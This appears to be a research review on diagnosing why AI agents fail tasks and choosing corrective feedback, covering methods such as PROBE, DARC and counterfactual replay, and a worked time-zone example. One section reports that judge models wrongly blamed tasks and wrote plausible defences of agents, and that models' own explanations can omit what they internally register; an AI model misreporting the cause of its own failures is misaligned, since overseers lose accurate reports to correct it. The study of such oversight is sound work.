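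On tasks where the failure was hard to see, general advice to check every goal condition raised Opus's success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it was told the cause. Opus could look at the cubes again and still wrongly conclude that they were inside the box.

Opus seemed to do slightly worse when it was given a repair as well as the cause of the failure, succeeding in 25 of 30 runs instead of 28. Xie and colleagues suggest that agents followed the prescribed movements too rigidly when something slipped. But the drop may be due to chance, and GPT-6 Astra improved when it received the repair.

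Sonnet still failed in almost 40% of runs after it learned the cause. It held an object on the first grasp only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus, so it often had the right plan but could not carry it out.

The researchers built the obstacles themselves, so they already knew what caused each failure. These results therefore measure how much a perfect diagnosis helps, without counting the effort of making one. The percentages are also rough because each model had only 14 to 18 failures.

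Xie and colleagues tried to help agents find the causes of failures themselves, using a set of written rules called LEAF-Lite. The agent must test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before relying on it, and recheck finished steps. After a failure, it must write down what happened and change at least one important choice, not just the speed or force. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and its average token use fell from 5.0 million to 3.5 million per run. The rules came from studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so they might help less on other tasks.

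### When a correct diagnosis does not rescue the run

In most real failures, nobody knows the cause in advance. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system that looks for the cause in the record of a failed run. PROBE collects error messages, tool calls, test results and signs of repeated or stalled work. A language model turns this evidence into a diagnosis that separates why the task failed from what the agent did wrong.

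Another program then decides whether the diagnosis can guide another attempt. The record must support the diagnosis, and the guidance must specify what to revisit, what to do, how to check the result and when to stop. If the cause is outside the agent's control, such as a crashed server, PROBE gives only cautious advice.

In one example, an agent had to repair a cloud service that other programs could not reach. PROBE found that the service's settings named the wrong port, and that the agent had submitted its work without testing the connection. The guidance was to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, repeat the failed request, and submit only after the request succeeded.

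Zhao and colleagues tested PROBE on 257 failures in software repair, office workflows and cloud operations. The same agent retried each task once with the same budget, and only the information about its failure varied. Two engineers had independently assigned each failure to one of six causes, and a diagnosis counted as right if it matched theirs.

| Information for the second attempt | Right diagnoses | Tasks recovered |
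|---|---|---|
| Test result only | – | 2.3% |
| Test result and AgentOps summary of the run | 14.8% | 9.3% |
| Test result and LangSmith summary of the run | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| PROBE | 65.4% | 21.8% |

PROBE diagnosed 168 failures correctly, but only 56 tasks recovered in total, so at least 112 correctly diagnosed tasks failed again.

The six causes are broad, which may explain part of the gap. The most common was insufficient validation, where the agent had not properly checked its work. PROBE identified this in 81 of 83 cases, and 21 of them recovered. If an agent submitted a broken program without testing it, testing would have revealed the fault, but the agent might still not have known how to fix it. The diagnosis would then be true without naming the cause of the failure.

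Zhao and colleagues conclude that an accurate diagnosis is necessary but not sufficient for recovery. Their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient. Among 35 failures that arose while the agent was preparing or submitting its work, PROBE diagnosed 12 correctly and the agent recovered from 15, so at least three recoveries followed a wrong diagnosis. Some advice, such as to check the final files before submitting, can help regardless of what went wrong.

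The form of the guidance may matter as much as the diagnosis. On the 49 cloud tasks, PROBE and the LangSmith summary identified the cause equally well, but PROBE recovered 15 tasks and the summary recovered 8. This fits the finding that agents recover better from tool errors when a message specifies the call to make. But PROBE differs from the summaries in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues did not test its guidance with the diagnosis removed or replaced by a wrong one.

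PROBE's hints added only about 400 to 1,100 tokens to the agent's prompt, not counting the tokens used to write the diagnosis. The diagnosis took a median of 210 seconds per failure. That delay hardly matters to an engineer who will read the report later, but it could matter to someone waiting for the agent to try again.

### Diagnosing a type of task

An overseer can avoid diagnosing every failure separately by working out what usually goes wrong on a type of task and using the same repair each time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosis Before Recovery* with a method called DARC. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, agents often chose actions that were invalid or did not fit the situation. On AppWorld, they did not know the right sequence of steps for using the apps, and on a set of financial questions they gave answers in the wrong format.

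DARC first rules out repairs that do not address the common failure. It then tries the others on training tasks, alone and in sequence, and keeps the option with the highest value of

success rate − *λ* · max(0, cost − *τ*),

where *τ* is the cost of an ordinary attempt and *λ* sets how heavily any extra cost counts. That choice stays fixed during testing.

Wang and colleagues compared the matched repairs with a general playbook and with repairs meant for another type of failure. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

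| Task | No repair | Matched repair | General playbook | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.1% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | – | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Financial questions | 38.0% | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The matched repair did best each time, though the difference on AppWorld could be due to chance. Compared with no repair, the mismatched repairs did no clear harm, although Wang and colleagues describe them as actively conflicting with what the tasks required. The mismatched repair made almost no difference on the financial questions and raised success on ALFWorld by 12 points.

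On ALFWorld, telling the agent what was wrong did not help by itself. On the harder of two test sets, the agent succeeded in 39.6% of tasks without help and 38.8% with only the diagnosis. The full repair raised this to 90.3%. It ranked the available commands by rules, such as whether a command served the goal or repeated an earlier action, and showed the agent the top 12.

In this repair, the ranked list alone added 3.7 points and the accompanying instructions alone subtracted 0.8, but together they added 49.3. A list of 12 random commands cut the success rate of an agent using the general playbook from 54.5% to 25.4%. The gain therefore came from a repair carefully designed for household tasks, and the diagnosis was used only to select it.

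The diagnosis may not have been necessary to reach this accuracy. Wang and colleagues also let the method search the whole library of repairs on ALFWorld without a diagnosis, and it did equally well. Diagnosing first helped by leaving far fewer combinations to try.

Once DARC had chosen a repair, applying it cut the average household task from 34.6 steps to 15.8 and from 155 seconds to 10. To choose a repair, DARC needed training tasks whose success a program could check. When it used several repairs in sequence, it also relied on the benchmark's verifier during testing to detect when one had failed. Few real tasks come with such a verifier, and the extra attempts may account for part of DARC's lead where it used them.

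### Choosing one repair for a whole benchmark

Jin and colleagues also found it easier to choose one repair for a whole benchmark than to choose one for each task. They trained a program to pick the best set-up for Qwen from the text of each task, and its choices scored 39.4%. Predicting the type of failure first raised the score to 40.1%, but using one skill with the error-message harness on every task scored 45.3%.

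When the researchers used one run to pick the best set-up for each task and tested those choices on two other runs, the score was 49.2%, only four points above the fixed set-up.

Jin and colleagues tried sending a task to a stronger model only when Qwen's run ended with a visible problem, such as an error or a refusal. This did not help much either, adding about one point, because 89% of Qwen's failures showed no such problem.

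Jin and colleagues got better results from a small trial. They ran Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks with known answers from each benchmark, then used the higher-scoring model for the rest of that benchmark. This scored 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than Qwen on some benchmarks. It also cost 36% less, although that figure treats Qwen as free and leaves out the cost of obtaining the known answers. The trial required a way to tell which model had done better, but no diagnosis.

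## How to diagnose an error before choosing the feedback

Using one repair for a whole set of tasks works when most of the failures have the same cause. When the causes differ, or a wrong correction would do damage, an overseer can look for the cause of each failure by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the solver. Each test should distinguish between two causes that call for different feedback.

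### A procedure applied to one failed task

In a constructed example, a shop in New York asks a coding agent for a report that counts orders per day. One of the tests contains an order placed at 23:30 on 3 March. The agent's report counts it on 4 March, so the test fails. The shop's database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. But according to an incorrect comment in the code, the times are local.

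The overseer first works out the right answer by hand to check the test, which in this case is correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes coding failures caused by ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or broken environments, and warns that training on them as if they were the agent's errors corrupts what the agent learns.

The overseer then repeats the task five times from the start, without showing the agent its failed attempt, to tell whether the error is a slip or stable. All five attempts put the order on 4 March. If the agent made this mistake only half the time, five failures in a row would happen about 3% of the time, so a slip is unlikely. The wrong answers are also all the same, which suggests they share a cause.

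An overseer can test whether the agent misunderstood a request by restating it. For example, "orders per day" could mean UTC days, so the overseer asks for "orders per calendar day in New York" instead. The agent still fails, because it believes the stored times are already in New York time. The new wording should not contain any other help. "Convert the stored times from UTC to New York time" would also tell the agent that the times are stored in UTC. If the agent then succeeded, the overseer would not know whether the clearer request or the added fact had helped.

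Next, the overseer tells the agent only that the database stores times in UTC. All five attempts pass, so the agent can convert times and only lacked the information that it had to. If the model might have learned the fact in training, the overseer would also have to determine whether it never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it, but a model is unlikely to have seen this shop's settings.

To find out where the false belief came from, the overseer searches the record of the run for the first wrong step that affected the outcome. The agent read the comment at step 4, wrote code that relied on it at step 9 and failed the test at step 14. A critic that flagged step 9 would be right that the code was wrong but miss the reason. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. A mistake and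 its effect can be far apart. In a failed run from *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent misread a grade of B as an A at step 26, so it applied a full allowance instead of 80% at step 75.

The overseer also checks which tools and permissions the agent had, to tell whether it skipped a check or could not make it. Here the agent had no access to the database, so it could not have compared the comment with a stored order, and an instruction to check the data would have been useless. *AgentRx* (2026) lists several types of failure outside the agent's control, such as external blocks, requests that lack necessary information, and unreachable services.

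Finally, the overseer restores the run to just before step 4 and lets the agent continue, five times with the comment corrected and five times with it unchanged. The agent always passes with the corrected comment and never with the original, which is strong evidence that the comment caused the failure. The overseer should therefore correct the comment and give the agent no feedback. Training the agent on this failure might teach it to distrust accurate comments.

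Other results would have led to other responses:

| Test | Alternative result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the answer by hand | The order belongs to 4 March | Faulty test | No feedback; correct the test |
| Repeat the task | Four of five attempts pass | Slip | No feedback; keep a passing attempt |
| Restate the request | All five pass | Ambiguous request | Send the clearer request |
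| Supply the fact | All five still fail | The agent cannot convert times | Show a worked conversion |
| Find the first wrong step | The agent never read the comment | It assumed a time zone | "Look up the time zone first" |
| Check tools and permissions | The agent could have read a stored order | It skipped a check | "Compare the comment with a stored order" |
| Replay with the comment corrected | The agent still fails | Something other than the comment | State the fact in the request |

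### Making the replay trustworthy

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that showing what in an agent's history made it fail requires running a counterfactual experiment. Someone who only reads the finished record cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it.

They also show how a replay can mislead. They saved 24 states of a simulation in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

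None of these differences changed the final result, and the experiment involved no language model, so it is unclear how often such a fault would spoil a diagnosis. The overseer can detect the fault simply by comparing an unedited replay with the original run. When a company hosts the model and exact replay is impossible, the overseer can run several edited and several unedited copies and compare their success rates.

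The replay also has to start before the error changed anything outside the conversation. If the agent had already overwritten the shop's data, correcting the comment would not restore the data.

### How well models find errors

Most of these tests only require running the solver again, but finding the first wrong step takes judgement. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models did this on 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. On four of the five tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best model, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 52.9% of solutions.

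Correcting the errors was easier. A program deleted the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. PaLM 2 received no explanation of its mistake, so the experiment shows the value of locating an error but doesn't test the value of diagnosing it.

Finding errors is harder in multi-agent systems, where several models share a task. The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains records of failed runs in which annotators marked the agent and step responsible. Shah reports that the best accuracy at finding the step is about 14%. *DoVer* (2025) found that the labels partly explain the difficulty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 cases and judged the label uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and made a different mistake in each. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 53% on the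 other 15 cases and 7% on the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore asks models for a set of plausible steps with reasons, instead of a single cause.

*Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark, avoids uncertain labels by creating its own failures. It replays successful runs up to a chosen step and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail as a result. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 of these runs, from a text game. The models identified the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time.

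However, a simple classifier that looked only at the words in each step, in isolation, identified the faulty one every time. The inserted errors evidently had recognisable wording, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can diagnose ordinary failures. Xu and Gao used another benchmark with 55 failures that agents had produced on their own. A similar classifier was right on 20% of these, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each right on 54.5%.

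Newer models still struggle to diagnose real failures. Zhao, Gu and colleagues collected 270 failed runs by agents that operated computers or controlled simulated robots. Five models diagnosed each run, with tools for searching the record and inspecting images. The table shows scores for three of the models, on a scale of 0 to 100 with partial credit for nearly correct answers.

| Model | First wrong step | Type of error | Supporting evidence | Later effects |
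|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 | 35.6 | 75.7 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.1 | 31.3 | 67.1 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 | 21.1 |

All three models were much better at citing evidence than at identifying the error. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of how an error spread scored 84.9 for being supported by the record, but only 15.0 for matching the events annotators had marked. The matching was strict, since an event counted only if the model gave both the right step and the right stage of processing. Even so, an overseer could easily accept a well-supported account of the wrong error.

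Models do better on narrower questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a GPT-5.2 model that could run code judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. Its agreement with people was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. Zhao and colleagues' PROBE identified the correct cause, out of six broad ones, for 83% of software-repair failures.

Errors are hard to find even with a reference solution, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported for earlier models. When Maniparambil and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the reference solution, it quoted text within five sentences of a known error in 57% to 67% of wrong attempts. Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20% of attempts when it criticised its own work.

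### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the solver what went wrong would take less work, but whatever caused the error can also distort the solver's explanation. The coding agent in the constructed example still treats the comment as correct, so it might attribute the error to its handling of midnight and never mention the time zone.

A model's answer can also leave out information the model has. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) compared models' written answers with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier found the failing step in 44% of cases, while the model itself found it in 16% with the best prompting method. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 48% and 14%.

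The classifiers may have learned surface patterns instead of recognising errors. Xu and Gao trained a similar classifier on the activations of Qwen3-8B, and it detected 78% of inserted errors but only 31% of natural ones. But the natural errors came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

*Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker judges too often blamed the task for an agent's failures and wrote plausible defences of the agent. A solver with the same bias would blame the task for its own mistakes, and its developers might then discard failures that it could have learned from. An overseer can still use the solver's explanation as a hypothesis and test it with a replay.

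### Why a successful repair does not prove the diagnosis

A solver may succeed after a correction for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. When Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite a randomly chosen step, 5% to 22% of the wrong answers became right. Some of the chosen steps must have contained the real error, especially in short solutions, but the model also benefited from another try. The five unedited replays in the constructed example controlled for the effect of another try. Similarly, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that compares each changed action with a placebo, in which the agent continues from the same point with its original action.

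Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests a hypothesis about which step caused a failure by editing the message or plan at that step and rerunning the agents from there. On two sets of tasks, it turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes, and it confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of its hypotheses. A repeated failure counts against a hypothesis only if the agents carried out the edit. A success shows that the edit was sufficient, but not that the edited step was the only cause, since Ma and colleagues found failures that several different edits could each fix.

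Sometimes it is better to divide responsibility for an error among several steps. Shah changes steps alone and in combination to estimate how much each contributed. In a simulated run where two steps interacted, the total effect was 0.91, of which the method attributed 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other. This test used an artificial system with a known answer, so it does not show how well the method works on real agents.

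A repair can also hide the cause. If the overseer told the coding agent to subtract five hours from every stored time, the test for 3 March would pass. But New York is only four hours behind UTC in summer, so the report would then assign orders placed between midnight and 1 a.m. to the previous day. A test with a summer date would reveal the mistake.

### Choosing feedback when the cause is uncertain

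An overseer often has to respond before it knows the cause of an error. One option is to state what is known about the problem without prescribing a step. For example, "The database stores times in UTC" is true whatever caused the agent's mistake, and it lets the agent choose a suitable repair. "Subtract five hours" commits the agent to one repair, which is wrong during daylight saving time. Agents with expired credentials recovered more often when the error message gave only the cause than when it also included a command they could not run.

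This advice has exceptions, as with the agents that gave up when they learned only that they had reached a rate limit. If the overseer knows of a safe step that the solver can take, the overseer should name that step.

The overseer should also consider what each correction would do if the diagnosis were wrong. An unnecessary fact in a prompt usually does less harm than an instruction to rewrite working code or a change to the solver's weights. But no feedback is completely safe, since even an accurate and redundant description of an agent's surroundings sometimes caused failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

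For a solver that is rarely wrong, giving no feedback may be best. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues found that rewriting the first wrong step fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. At those rates, a solver that starts with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts with 99% would fall to 92.8%. Intervening only after a verifier had rejected the answer would have prevented this loss. Better error-finding would not have, because the program already had the exact location of each mistake.

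Before training on a correction, developers can try it in the prompt on a small sample. They might take 20 tasks that the solver usually fails and 20 that it usually passes, and run each with the correction and with a plain retry. The first group shows how often the correction fixes a failure, and the second shows how often it disrupts a success. If the correction disrupts none of the 20 successes, its true disruption rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A sample this small can therefore reveal a very harmful correction but cannot show that a correction is safe.

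A correction that works in a prompt may still do harm in training. In one case, training a model on true answers taught it new facts at the expense of old ones. A sensible next step would be to do a short training run and test the model on tasks unlike those in the training data.

### When diagnosis costs more than it returns

Diagnosing a single failure in the constructed example took 25 extra attempts. Suppose each attempt costs 12 cents, so the diagnosis costs $3, and a successful repair is worth $10. These figures and the following ones are invented.

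Without a diagnosis, the overseer could send a general correction, such as advice to check assumptions about the data, and 30% of failed tasks would then succeed. With a diagnosis, it can choose a specific correction. This works 60% of the time if the diagnosis is right but only 20% of the time if it is wrong, and the diagnosis is right 60% of the time. The expected success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

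The specific correction is therefore worth $4.40 on average, or $1.40 after paying for the diagnosis. The general correction is worth $3.00, so it is the better choice even though it fixes fewer tasks.

In general, diagnosis pays when

*v*[*qm* + (1 − *q*)*w* − *g*] > *c*,

where *v* is the value of a repaired task, *q* is the chance that the diagnosis is right, and *c* is its cost. The success rates are *m* for a correction that matches the cause, *w* for one that does not, and *g* for the general correction. In this example, even a diagnosis that was always right would only break even. If it were right less than 25% of the time, the overseer would do better with the general correction even if diagnosis were free.

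At the original 60% accuracy, diagnosis would become worthwhile once a task was worth more than about $21. It is also worthwhile when one diagnosis applies to many failures. If 100 failures shared a cause, a single diagnosis would bring the expected value of the specific correction to $437, compared with $300 for the general one. Testing the correction on a few of those failures first could also reveal a wrong diagnosis before the overseer applied it to the rest.

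Adding detail to a diagnosis may help only a little. Zhao, Gu and colleagues gave five models human-checked diagnoses of the 270 failed runs and had them try to recover. The models recovered 30.9% of the time when the diagnosis gave only the error's location and type, and 31.9% when it also included the evidence and the error's later effects. If a repaired task is worth $10, the extra detail is worth about 10 cents per failure. It raised recovery by 2.5 points for failures that could only be confirmed from images, but recovery fell by 0.6 points for failures that text alone could confirm.
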